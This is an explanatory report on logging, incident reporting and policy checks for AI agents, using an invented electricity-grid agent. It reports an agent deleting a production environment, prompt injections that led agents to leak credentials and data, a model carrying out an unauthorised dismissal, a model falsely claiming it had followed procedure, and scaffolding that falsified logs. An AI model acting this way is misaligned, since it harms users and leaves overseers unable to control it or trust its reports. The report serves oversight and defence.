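# Incident Notification and Policy Compliance Checking for Autonomous AI Agents

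## What has to be checked and reported when an AI agent acts for an organisation

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools to take actions such as sending commands, moving money and editing records. An organisation that uses an agent this way needs two routines. Compliance checking tests the agent's actions and their results against the organisation's operational rules and insurance contracts. Incident notification tells the people who have to act on a bad outcome, first inside the organisation and then outside. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations already have formal systems for reporting accidents. Agents make the job harder because they choose their own steps and can take thousands a day with nobody watching.

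Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) report in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. In another case they describe, an attacker hid instructions in a web page, and an agent browsing the page for its user followed them and sent the user's login credentials to an outside server. After incidents like these, someone has to work out what the agent did, who is responsible and who needs to be told.

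### What an agent is and how it acts

Nobody has settled on one definition of an AI agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) concedes this in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and lists common features instead: some independent planning, and action over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. (IMDA revised the framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).)

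Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, explain why it matters for reporting that an agent pursues a goal. An AI system that does one task, such as labelling an image, usually turns one input into one output, and an investigator often needs to examine only that pair. Pursuing a goal takes many steps, so an incident spreads across a series of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory reads, each of which may look harmless on its own.

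A language model by itself only produces text. To act, an agent needs tools, which are connections to other systems. In a typical tool call, the model writes a request that names the tool and gives its inputs, such as a switch number and the word "open". Ordinary code around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, puts the request into the right format and passes it on. The other system carries out the request and returns a result. The scaffolding adds that result to the model's next input, and the model picks its next step.

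An agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, so an organisation that captures every call has captured every action. These records are harder to interpret when the agent's tool is a whole computer and browser, which IMDA notes lets it do anything a person could do with the same machine. A log of its calls may be just a list of clicks and keystrokes, and it takes work to learn from it that the agent paid an invoice.

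IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things it has permission to do, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide when and how to do them. An agent that can only read a database has a small action-space, even if it plans freely. Autonomy ranges from a person approving every step to people only observing and perhaps auditing the work afterwards. When an agent can change things and nobody approves the changes, most of the checking has to be automated.

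### An invented example

A hypothetical electricity distributor in an EU country runs the local lines into homes and businesses. It uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance and send switching commands, which open or close switches on the network to cut or restore power on a line. A software company supplies the agent under its own name. The agent takes about 20,000 actions a day, or about one every four seconds. Most are routine, such as reading a load figure, moving a repair crew's slot or updating a record. A person who spent thirty seconds reviewing each action would need about 167 hours to review one day's actions, which is why IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

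The distributor has set two operational rules for the agent:

- Rule 1: the agent must not cut power to a line that serves a hospital without a named engineer's approval.
- Rule 2: the agent may send at most three switching commands an hour.

At 02:10 on a Monday, the agent sends its fourth switching command within an hour. Power fails for 14,000 customers for three hours, and the loss is 1.9 million euros.

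Rule 2 is crude, because a fourth command is not dangerous in itself and a good engineer might send ten on a stormy night. The limit is meant to cap how far a mistaken plan can run before a person has a chance to notice it. At 02:11, the control room staff can see dead lines and hear telephones, but they may not know that the agent was involved.

### Who stands behind the agent

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has terms for the two parties closest to the agent. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal non-professional use. In the invented example, the software company is the provider and the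 electricity company is the deployer.

The Act uses "distributor" and "operator" differently from the power industry. In the Act, a distributor is a firm in the supply chain that makes an AI system available to others, and "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and several other roles. An electricity distributor that uses an agent is a deployer under the Act.

One organisation can be both provider and deployer. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so an electricity company that built its own agent and ran it under its own name would hold both roles and have no separate provider to refer questions to. A provider may also depend on another company that made the underlying AI model.

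An outcome also affects people and firms outside that pair. The user, here a control-room engineer, gives the agent its tasks or watches over it. The electricity company's insurer may owe it money for the loss, usually on condition that the company sends notice in time. The outcome can also affect the owners of other systems that the agent touches. IMDA lists disruption to connected systems among the main risks of agents, giving as examples an agent that deletes a live codebase and one that overloads an outside system with requests. On an electricity network the connection can be physical. A water company whose pumps run off one of the dead lines also suffers a loss, and it has no access to the agent's records.

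IMDA warns that involving many parties at different stages diffuses accountability, and advises organisations to allocate responsibilities clearly, both internally and with outside vendors. Otherwise, an electricity company and a software company, for example, might first discuss who is responsible for what during an incident.

### Incident, near miss and rule violation

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew them up after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

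- (a) injury to people or harm to their health;
- (b) disruption to the way critical infrastructure is managed or run;
- (c) human rights violations, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, labour rights or intellectual property;
- (d) harm to property, to communities or to the environment.

An AI hazard is defined in the same way as an AI incident, with the same four harms, but the harm has not happened and the event "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

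The definition of an incident is broad. It covers events that result from using a system, even without a malfunction, and events to which a system contributed only indirectly. Perset and Aranda's notes include events that arise between two or more AI systems, including agents, and class financial loss to an organisation as harm to property. Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, which matters for software that acts 20,000 times a day. The invented outage is clearly an AI incident if the agent caused or contributed to it, because it disrupts critical infrastructure and costs 1.9 million euros.

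A near miss is an event in which an AI system could have led to harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, but a hazard can also exist when nothing has happened. If the electricity company had given its agent the power to open hospital lines and forgotten to install the approval step, the hazard would have existed from the day the agent went live, even before it sent a command.

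A rule violation is different because the organisation sets the standard. IMDA's nearest term is "unauthorised actions", which are actions outside an agent's permitted scope or authority. Its example is almost identical to Rule 1: an agent skips the human approval that company policy requires. IMDA separates these from "erroneous actions", which are mistakes such as making an appointment for the wrong date. An agent can make such mistakes while acting within its authority, and an unauthorised action may still be sensible.

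So harm and rule-breaking vary independently, as a few variants of the Monday night show.

| What the agent does at 02:10 | Harm | Rule 2 | What the event is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a fourth command in the hour; 14,000 customers lose power | Yes | Broken | Incident and rule violation |
| Sends a third command, to the wrong switch; the same customers lose power | Yes | Kept | Incident |
| Sends a fourth command that would have cut the same lines, but a safety device blocks it | No | Broken | Near miss and rule violation |
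| Sends a fourth command to a line that a crew has already disconnected | No | Broken | Rule violation |

An organisation has to watch for outages as well as broken rules, because the third command was permitted and still caused an outage. It also needs to know about the command that the safety device blocked, even though no outage followed, because the device may not be there next time.

The OECD's severity scale has five levels, which are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Perset and Aranda accept that each jurisdiction may set its own threshold for "serious". The EU AI Act separately defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to one of the harms the Act lists, and its reporting duties apply to that narrower class.

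### The order of work

Five steps lead from an agent's action to a message that someone outside the organisation can rely on.

1. Record. The organisation keeps a trace, the ordered record of the agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and results. For the Monday night it must hold at least the four switching commands and their times, or nobody can count to four.
2. Check. Software tests each action, and later each outcome, against the operational rules and the insurance contract. A check on the action can run before the command leaves, and here it could have stopped the fourth one. A check on the outcome has to wait until there is an outcome.
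3. Attribute. Someone, or some program, links the outcome to a particular agent and to the party answerable for it, and writes down how confident the finding is.
4. Alert. A message goes to the people inside the organisation who must act, such as the engineer on duty.
5. Give notice. A formal message goes to each outside party that has a right to one: the insurer, customers, owners of affected systems, a public authority.

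Recording has to come first because nobody can do it afterwards. Pustozerova and colleagues stress that an agent combines tools, data and other agents while it runs, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Rerunning the agent later may not reproduce them.

Compliance with written rules is also easier to check than whether the agent chose well. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the AI Act's accuracy requirement presupposes a fixed standard of correct output, and that many agent tasks have none. Their example is allocating housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. Two engineers could disagree about whether the fourth command was reasonable, but they can establish that it was the fourth by counting. Checking Rule 1 requires a list of the lines that serve hospitals and a file of approvals to match against the command.

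The order shows what depends on what, but it should not be used as a timetable. The engineer on duty needs to know about dead lines at once, long before anyone can identify the cause. A sensible organisation therefore sends an early alert with a provisional attribution, or none, and corrects it as evidence comes in. Mistakes in notices to outsiders are harder to correct, because an insurer or an authority will keep the first version it received.

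### Why an attribution event matters

An attribution event is the recorded finding that the third step produces. Before that finding, the outage at the electricity company could have been caused by a storm, a failed component or a digger cutting a cable. The broken rule doesn't prove that the agent caused it. If the agent sent a fourth command at 02:10 and the power failed at 02:10, the command might have caused the outage, or a worn part might have failed in the same minute. Until somebody establishes the cause, no one has been assigned responsibility, and the engineers, the software company and the insurer can each reasonably wait for the others.

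The finding also has to state how the agent is linked to the incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 items for an incident report, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory item is how the AI system relates to the incident, with choices that include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error. In the Monday outage, if the command opened the wrong switch, the software company has to look for a defect. If the command only shifted load onto a line that the electricity company had neglected, much of the cause lies with the electricity company. If an engineer typed the wrong limit into the agent's settings, the agent may have done what its instructions allowed.

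More than one of these can be true. Ezell and colleagues treat an agent incident as the result of a chain of causes that includes the agent's design, the circumstances of its use and its errors at the time. Pustozerova and colleagues go further and doubt that there will always be a single truth about what happened. An attribution event is therefore the organisation's own finding, including its stated confidence, and an insurer or a court can challenge it.

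An incident involving an AI agent can also start the time limit that a law or contract sets for giving notice. Under the AI Act, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk AI system (a class defined in the Act that doesn't include every agent) must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report must be made no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits for the gravest cases. If a provider concludes on Wednesday that its high-risk agent probably caused a serious incident on Monday, it must report then rather than wait until the fifteenth day.

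If nobody makes a finding, the outer limit for reporting still runs from when the company becomes aware of a serious incident, though the article leaves some room to argue about what the company must be aware of. A serious incident is by definition an incident or malfunction of an AI system, so a company that knows only that the power went out could claim that it was not yet aware of one. A regulator could answer that a company whose agent was sending switching commands that night had every reason to check. The second reading seems safer to plan for, because a company that takes three weeks to check its own records would have to defend the delay as well as the outage. The article also allows an incomplete first report with a complete one to follow, so if someone finds that the agent was probably involved, it is worth recording the finding and the time that same night.

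## Recording what the agent did

The electricity company has to consult the agent's trace to decide on the Monday night whether the agent was probably involved. A list of commands and times won't show why the agent sent the fourth command, whose permissions it used, or whether someone had tampered with the information it was working from. The company can answer those questions only if its software recorded the relevant information at the time.

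### What to log

| What to log | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|
| Messages between people and the agent | What did anyone ask the agent to do? |
| The full context at each step | What information did the model have, and was any of it false or planted? |
| Reasoning text | What plan did the model write out before it acted? |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | What did the agent do, and how did the other system respond? |
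| Memory reads and writes | Did an old note steer the agent, and where did the note come from? |
| Versions of the model, scaffolding and tools | Did something change shortly before the incident? |
| The identity used for each call | Whose permissions did the agent act with? |
| Who delegated the task | Which person or agent started the work? |
| Intended and actual autonomy | Should a person have approved this step, and did anyone? |

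Ordinary software logs usually lack the full context, meaning all the model's input at a given step: its standing instructions, the user's messages, retrieved documents and earlier tool results. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that planted material may be in the context only briefly and leave no trace after the incident. Missing context limited the analysis of EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data. Working from public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could establish what happened but not why the agent complied. They argue that investigators would need the email the agent took in, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text to explain why.

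Reasoning text needs careful reading because, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its action. If the agent wrote "third command this hour" before it sent the fourth, that would suggest a miscount worth investigating, but investigators would still have to count the commands from the tool calls.

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording a version number for each data source, and keeping a full copy where no versioning exists or where the agent can write to the source. An agent's memory, meaning notes it saves and reads again in later work, is one such writable source. They also distinguish the autonomy the designers intended from the autonomy the agent exercised during the incident. For example, the design may include an approval step that never ran.

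### Two schemes for the same job

Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts from universities and industry on what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. Their 17 elements fall into three groups: the agent and the path it took, its capabilities, and its sub-agents and how they communicate. Ezell and colleagues sort the information into activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools, and note which kinds of cause each item can help to test.

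Both schemes include messages, reasoning text and tool use. Ezell and colleagues mainly want to know why an agent went wrong, so they ask for some items that are not among the 17 elements. These include change logs for training data and scaffolding, settings such as the random seed, the state of a tool before and after the agent used it, and access to the same model version so investigators can rerun the event. Pustozerova and colleagues mainly want to know how an attacker got in. They add memory reads and writes, which can expose tampering, and records of delegation and trust boundaries, which can show where a breach began. They also want the messages between agents, because interactions between agents can cause a fault even when each agent works as expected.

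The difference would matter on the Monday night. If the software company had introduced a counting error when it changed the scaffolding the Friday before, the change log would probably reveal it. If someone had planted a false note about a line being out of service, the company would need the memory records. Nobody knows which kind of incident is coming, so an organisation whose agent controls physical equipment has good reason to keep both sets of records. The evidence for either list is thin, though. One rests on expert judgement and the other on methods borrowed from accident investigation, and neither group of researchers measured whether investigators find causes more often with the full list.

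### Identity and delegation

An agent can act under its own account or its user's. If the invented agent borrowed the control-room engineer's account, the network's control system would log the fourth command as the engineer's, and the engineer might have trouble proving otherwise. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want a record of the identity behind each tool call.

The most developed proposal for doing this is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) would give every agent exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials cryptographically tied to it. The draft advises against long-lived keys because anyone who holds one can use it, and the key doesn't identify them. When the agent needs access to a tool, an authorization server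 (a separate system that grants permissions) issues a token. One field of the token names the agent and another names the person or system it is acting for, so each request includes a record of the delegation.

The draft also sets a minimum for audit records:

- the agent's identifier
- the user or system it acts for
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and whether the server allowed it
- the time and a correlation identifier, a label that lets an auditor match records of the same action in different systems
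- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that this minimum leaves out the action's inputs, such as an email's recipient. On the electricity network, such a log would show that the agent sent a permitted switching command but not which switch it opened.

Approvals raise a similar problem. In an example Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent emails a document to an outside address after someone clicks to confirm in its chat window. The authorization server holds no matching permission, and the agent's interface is the only source for the confirmation. Rule 1 requires a named engineer's approval, so the electricity company should store that approval, and the exact line it covers, in a system the agent cannot write to.

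By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, which is still a work in progress. A separate IETF draft on auditing argues that existing audit mechanisms often record isolated events and do not consistently represent delegation or what the user intended.

### Common trace formats

An event is hard to follow through several systems if each supplier uses its own field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, is developing shared names for AI agents. Its basic unit is a span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. As of April 2026, its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specify that a span includes the type of operation, such as "execute_tool", and, where available, the agent's identifier, name and version, the model requested and a conversation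 identifier.

System instructions and message history are opt-in, so a company that installs conforming software with the default settings may find after an incident that it has timings and names but no context. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* criticises the fields for identifying the software that ran but not who authorised it or under what limits. Those fields suit a developer who is debugging, but an auditor needs more.

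The names in the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions may also change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. A company can adopt them now, but it should store the version it used with each trace and add its own fields for delegation and approval.

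### One entry from the Monday night

The invented agent's entry for the fourth command might look like this.

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | sw-0210 | Matches this entry to the control system's own log |
| Time | Monday 02:10:07, with date and time zone | Places the command within the hour |
| Agent | switching-agent, version 3.2 | Identifies the software that acted |
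| Model and scaffolding | Exact version of each | Lets investigators look for recent changes |
| Account used | The agent's own account | Separates its commands from the engineer's |
| Acting for | Control-room engineer, under the night maintenance plan | Shows who delegated the task |
| Tool and inputs | Switching command: open switch 27 | States exactly what the agent requested |
| Result | Accepted by the control system at 02:10:08 | Shows that the command arrived |
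| Memory read | Maintenance notes, version 58 | Identifies the notes the agent relied on |
| Context and reasoning text | Location of the stored copy, and its hash | Lets investigators retrieve the text and check it |
| Intended autonomy | May act alone, up to three switching commands an hour | States the limit in force |
| Actual autonomy | Acted alone, no approval on file | Shows what happened in practice |
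| Previous hash and own hash | 305 and 372 | Exposes later edits |

A real system would write this as two entries with the same correlation identifier, one before it sends the command and one when the result returns. If the software crashed in between, the first entry would still record the attempt.

The entry has no field showing that this was the fourth command. A checker has to count the earlier entries, which is better than trusting the agent's own count. The entry also leaves out the power failure, because the agent's log records only that the control system accepted the command.

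### Protecting the log with a hash chain

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and changing the text changes the value. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry holds a sequence number, the previous entry's hash and its own hash, calculated with the standard function SHA-256. Verification software recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

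A toy version computes each hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the time (as a number) and the switch number, and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from 500 and holds only the four switching commands. The times and switch numbers are invented too.

| Entry | Time | Switch | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:22 | 31 | 500 × 7 + 122 + 31 = 3,653 | 653 |
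| 2 | 01:40 | 18 | 653 × 7 + 140 + 18 = 4,729 | 729 |
| 3 | 01:58 | 44 | 729 × 7 + 158 + 44 = 5,305 | 305 |
| 4 | 02:10 | 27 | 305 × 7 + 210 + 27 = 2,372 | 372 |

Suppose somebody wants to hide the breach of Rule 2 and changes the time of entry 1 from 01:22 to 01:02, so that only three commands fall within the hour. The hash of entry 1 is now 633, which doesn't match the stored 653. If the forger replaces 653 with 633, the hash of entry 2 no longer matches, and correcting each entry breaks the next. If the forger recomputes every hash, the log is consistent, but its last hash is 512 instead of 372.

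The toy rule is easy to cheat because changing the time to 01:02 and the switch to 51 still gives 653. Nobody knows a practical way to change a record and keep the same SHA-256 hash.

Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate every hash, or delete the fourth entry and leave a valid chain that ends at 305. To expose either change, a party outside the forger's control has to hold the last hash, 372. *aiAuthZ* lets operators copy the latest hash to external storage that nobody can overwrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that without such a step, outsiders still have to trust the operator. An entry is also unprotected until the next copy, so if the electricity company deposits a hash with an outside service on the hour, someone could rewrite the 02:10 entry undetected until 03:00.

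### An intact log can still be incomplete

A hash chain protects what the software wrote down, but it can't reveal that the software wrote something false or left something out. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tested this by making a coding agent's scaffolding falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs the scaffolding left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

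Dai and colleagues also audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Records can have gaps without any bad intent. In 19 of 28 runs, the records saved by SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, lacked tool calls the model had requested, because the agent's scaffolding rejected certain replies and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Those calls never ran, so no action went missing, but a company that wants to learn from near misses would still want to know that its agent had requested them.

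Comparing an agent's record with a second log can expose alterations that readers miss. When Dai and colleagues altered single items in records, the best AI reader caught about half without also flagging many clean records, and panels of three people caught 37 percent. The test environment also kept its own log outside the scaffolding, at the points where the agent called the model and acted on its surroundings. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The experiments covered software-repair tasks, and the researchers made the alterations themselves, so the exact rates may not carry over to a power network. A second log should still help there, because a single record leaves a reader nothing to compare it with.

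The electricity company's network control system already logs the commands it receives, so software can compare that log with the agent's. A command missing from the agent's log means that the log dropped an entry or somebody else used the account, while one missing from the control system's log may never have arrived. In Zhao's constructed example, a mail gateway shows four emails but the agent's log shows only three, and nobody can tell who sent the fourth because the account is shared. Giving the agent its own account removes most of that doubt.

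### How long to keep the logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)). According to Zhao, after this year's amendments these requirements start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act specifies no log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

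Keeping logs for six months may not be enough to investigate an attack that builds up slowly, as Pustozerova and colleagues warn. Suppose that in January someone plants a false note in the agent's memory about which lines are safe to switch off, and the agent first acts on it in September. If the company deletes logs after six months, investigators can see that the agent read the note but not who wrote it or when. A sensible rule would be to keep the record of each memory write for as long as the note exists, plus the normal retention period. These records would take up little storage, because an agent writes far fewer notes than it takes actions.

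Different records can be kept for different periods. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* sets a default of 90 days for traces. After an incident, it sets a period of the investigation plus three years for policy decisions, approvals and the agent's identity data. A deployer relying on those traces to meet the AI Act's logging duty would have to keep them for at least six months. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies set a default period, extend it when they need to investigate, and start with a longer one where incidents are more likely or more serious. They also mention that some AI companies offer approved customers agreements under which the provider stores no data by default. An organisation with such an agreement can't get a missing trace from the provider, so it must keep its own.

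### Cost, confidentiality and personal data

Storage is probably not the main obstacle for an organisation the size of the invented distributor. If the context for each action averaged 100 kilobytes (an assumed figure), 20,000 actions a day would produce 2 gigabytes a day and about 370 gigabytes in six months, which fits on one ordinary disk. An agent that relies on screenshots would need far more. Searching, versioning and protecting the records take more effort than storing them, and Pustozerova and colleagues list the efficient handling of such records as an open research problem.

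Confidentiality is harder, because a full trace collects sensitive information in one place. The distributor's trace might include network diagrams, crew members' names and the addresses of customers who depend on medical equipment at home. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to keep no more personal data than their purpose needs, a principle known as data minimisation. Pustozerova and colleagues accept that this is in tension with extensive logging and do not claim to know how to balance the two. They distinguish what an organisation logs from what it discloses, so an organisation that keeps a full trace need not include all of it in an external report.

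Some conflicts have technical solutions. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens among their elements, but anyone who stole a log containing working tokens could use them. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an identifier or a hash of the token instead, which still shows which permission the agent used. For message text, *aiAuthZ* describes storing the content in encrypted form and calculating the chain from its hash. When the retention period ends, the software erases the content and keeps the entry, so the chain still verifies. The company can then prove that a message existed and what decision followed, but it can't recover the wording. The remaining hash can still reveal a short, predictable text such as a phone number, because anyone with the hash can test guesses against it.

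The electricity company could reasonably keep tool calls, identities and approvals for years, because they contain little personal data and are enough to settle most disputes about what happened. It could keep full context and reasoning text for a shorter time, limit access to a few named people, and suspend deletion as soon as an incident occurs. The suspension has to cover records from the weeks or months before the outage as well as from the night itself, and Pustozerova and colleagues found no agreement on how far back it should go.

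## Checking actions and outcomes against operational rules

A complete trace shows the electricity company that its agent sent four switching commands within an hour. The company still needs a way to check those commands against Rule 2, preferably before the agent sends the fourth. The simplest way is to put the staff manual in the agent's context and rely on the agent to follow it. Several studies in 2026 measured how well that works.

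### How often agents follow written policy

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks in ten fictional companies. Each task came with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages and a short request, such as dealing with the day's unread email. Programs checked the final state of the files, mailboxes and calendars against 824 criteria, covering outcomes the handbook required or forbade. A run passed only if it met every criterion for its task. The researchers ran each of 30 model configurations four times on each task. In July 2026 the best configuration, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2 percent of runs, and no other developer's model reached 25 percent.

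Two of the failures bear directly on Rule 1. In one task, the handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but the order in the inbox came from a vice-president who was not one of them. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run the researchers examined. In one of those runs, it searched for the written authorisation, found none and went ahead. In another task, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request that relied on an expired lab result, without opening the file, and then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. An agent's own statement that it complied is therefore poor evidence of compliance.

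The other main benchmark is the τ-bench family, created by the software company Sierra. It has an agent act as a customer-service employee with a written policy, a database and a simulated customer. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some tasks in the second version require the agent to refuse, and others require it to change a record correctly. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80 percent of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first try. On a newer banking test, where the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents, GPT-5.5 led, passing 37.4 percent of tasks on the first try and 20.6 percent on all four tries.

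An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) separated task failures from rule violations in 2,640 trials where the task included something the agent must not do. The agent did nothing forbidden in 91.2 percent of trials, and most failures came from unfinished work. The 8.8 percent violation rate would still be high for an agent that can cut power.

Smaller models do worse. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an open-weight model on the airline tasks and found that 66.3 percent of its record-changing calls broke at least one policy clause they had encoded. The figure fell to 36.8 percent under a looser reading of the clause about when the customer must confirm.

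### From a sentence to a rule that software can test

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) breaks a written rule into a decision (allow or deny), subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. For operational rules, it also helps to write down the exceptions and the default that applies when no rule fits or a fact is missing. The invented distributor's two rules then look like this.

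| Part | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Block | Block |
| Subject | The switching agent | The switching agent |
| Action | Any command that cuts power | Any command that opens or closes a switch |
| Resource | A line that serves a hospital | Any switch on the network |
| Condition | None; the rule always applies | The agent has already sent three such commands in the past 60 minutes |
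| Exception | A named engineer has approved this command for this line | None |
| Default | Block if a fact is missing | Block if the history is missing |

The table leaves out each rule's purpose. Software doesn't test the purpose, but people need it to interpret the rule in cases its writer never considered.

Filling in the table exposes gaps in the original sentence. Rule 1 is about lines, but the agent's command names a switch. Opening a switch may black out a line or may leave it supplied from its other end, so the checker needs a model of the network to work out which lines would lose power. The list of hospital lines has to be current, and somebody has to decide whether a dialysis clinic belongs on it. With those facts available, Rule 1 becomes a short test:

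```
lines = lines that would lose supply if command runs
allow command if, for every line in lines:
    line does not serve a hospital
    or a named engineer approved this command for this line
if any of these facts is missing: block
```

The agent must not be able to change the other facts used in a check, just as it must not be able to change the stored approvals. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a checker that takes its facts from the live database and its own journal of events, so a claim in the agent's context that the customer has approved has no effect. The checker ties each approval to one specific proposal and accepts it only once. For example, an engineer's approval to open switch 27 tonight does not cover opening it tomorrow.

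Sankar and colleagues use three kinds of rule. A permit allows a class of actions, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks an action outright. The checker blocks any action that no permit covers, and a broad permit can't override an unmet requirement. The checker also blocks an action if a fact is missing or garbled, a design called fail-closed. Rule 1 is a requirement, so the company would need a separate permit that lets the agent send switching commands.

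### Why Rule 2 needs the history

Many organisations already use a policy engine, a program that takes a request and a set of rules and returns a decision. Open Policy Agent is a widely used engine that works with common cloud and infrastructure software, and its rules use a language called Rego. Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. Either could evaluate Rule 1 if the company supplies the facts with each request.

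Rule 2 is harder because nothing in the fourth command reveals that it is the fourth. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, note that Cedar is stateless by design, meaning that it judges each request without remembering earlier ones, and that this limits rules about the order of actions. Some other component has to keep the history and count:

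```
recent = switching commands this agent sent
         in the 60 minutes before command
allow command if count(recent) < 3
if the history is missing: block
```

| Command | Earlier commands in the past 60 minutes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 01:22, switch 31 | 0 | Allow |
| 01:40, switch 18 | 1 | Allow |
| 01:58, switch 44 | 2 | Allow |
| 02:10, switch 27 | 3 | Block |

Had this check run before dispatch, the agent could not have sent another command until 02:22, when the first one left the window.

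The count can fail if the agent issues two commands at the same instant, because the checker might find two earlier commands for each and let both through. Sankar and colleagues avoid a similar problem by having the checker log an approved call before the tool runs, so the next check includes it.

Researchers have built several languages for rules of this kind. Sankar and colleagues provide operators for "the previous event", "at some earlier time" and "continuously since", each of which can be limited to a time window. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a language with terms such as Before and After, and its checker tests whether the trace would still comply if the proposed call were appended. AgentSpec, as *Think Before You Act* (2026) summarises it, expresses a rule as a trigger, a test and an enforcement action. For Rule 2, the trigger would be an outgoing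 switching command, the test would be the count, and the enforcement action could be to block the command or ask the engineer on duty.

*Tether* (2026) illustrates the difference with a file-upload rule written in several languages. The Cedar version lists the report file that the agent may upload. The version in Dogwood, a language that takes earlier events into account, forbids uploading any file that the agent copied from a list of servers and has not rewritten since. If the agent copied the server list over the report, the Cedar version would still allow the upload because the report's file name is permitted.

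### Letting a model translate the manual

A company can write the tests by hand if it has two rules, but will probably want to have a language model write them if it has a 100-page manual. Published accuracy figures vary widely, so it is important to know what each one measures.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy asked a model to translate 372 written access rules into Rego. A single prompt produced a fully correct rule for 15.3 percent of them. A longer process reached 50.3 percent. It split each sentence into its parts, wrote the rule, tested it and sent errors back for repair. Most of the remaining failures were visible, because the process rejected 166 sentences for lacking a clear subject, action or resource. A rule counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style check and passed tests generated by the same process. If the process misread a sentence, it could therefore put the same mistake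 into the rule and the tests, and the wrong rule could pass.

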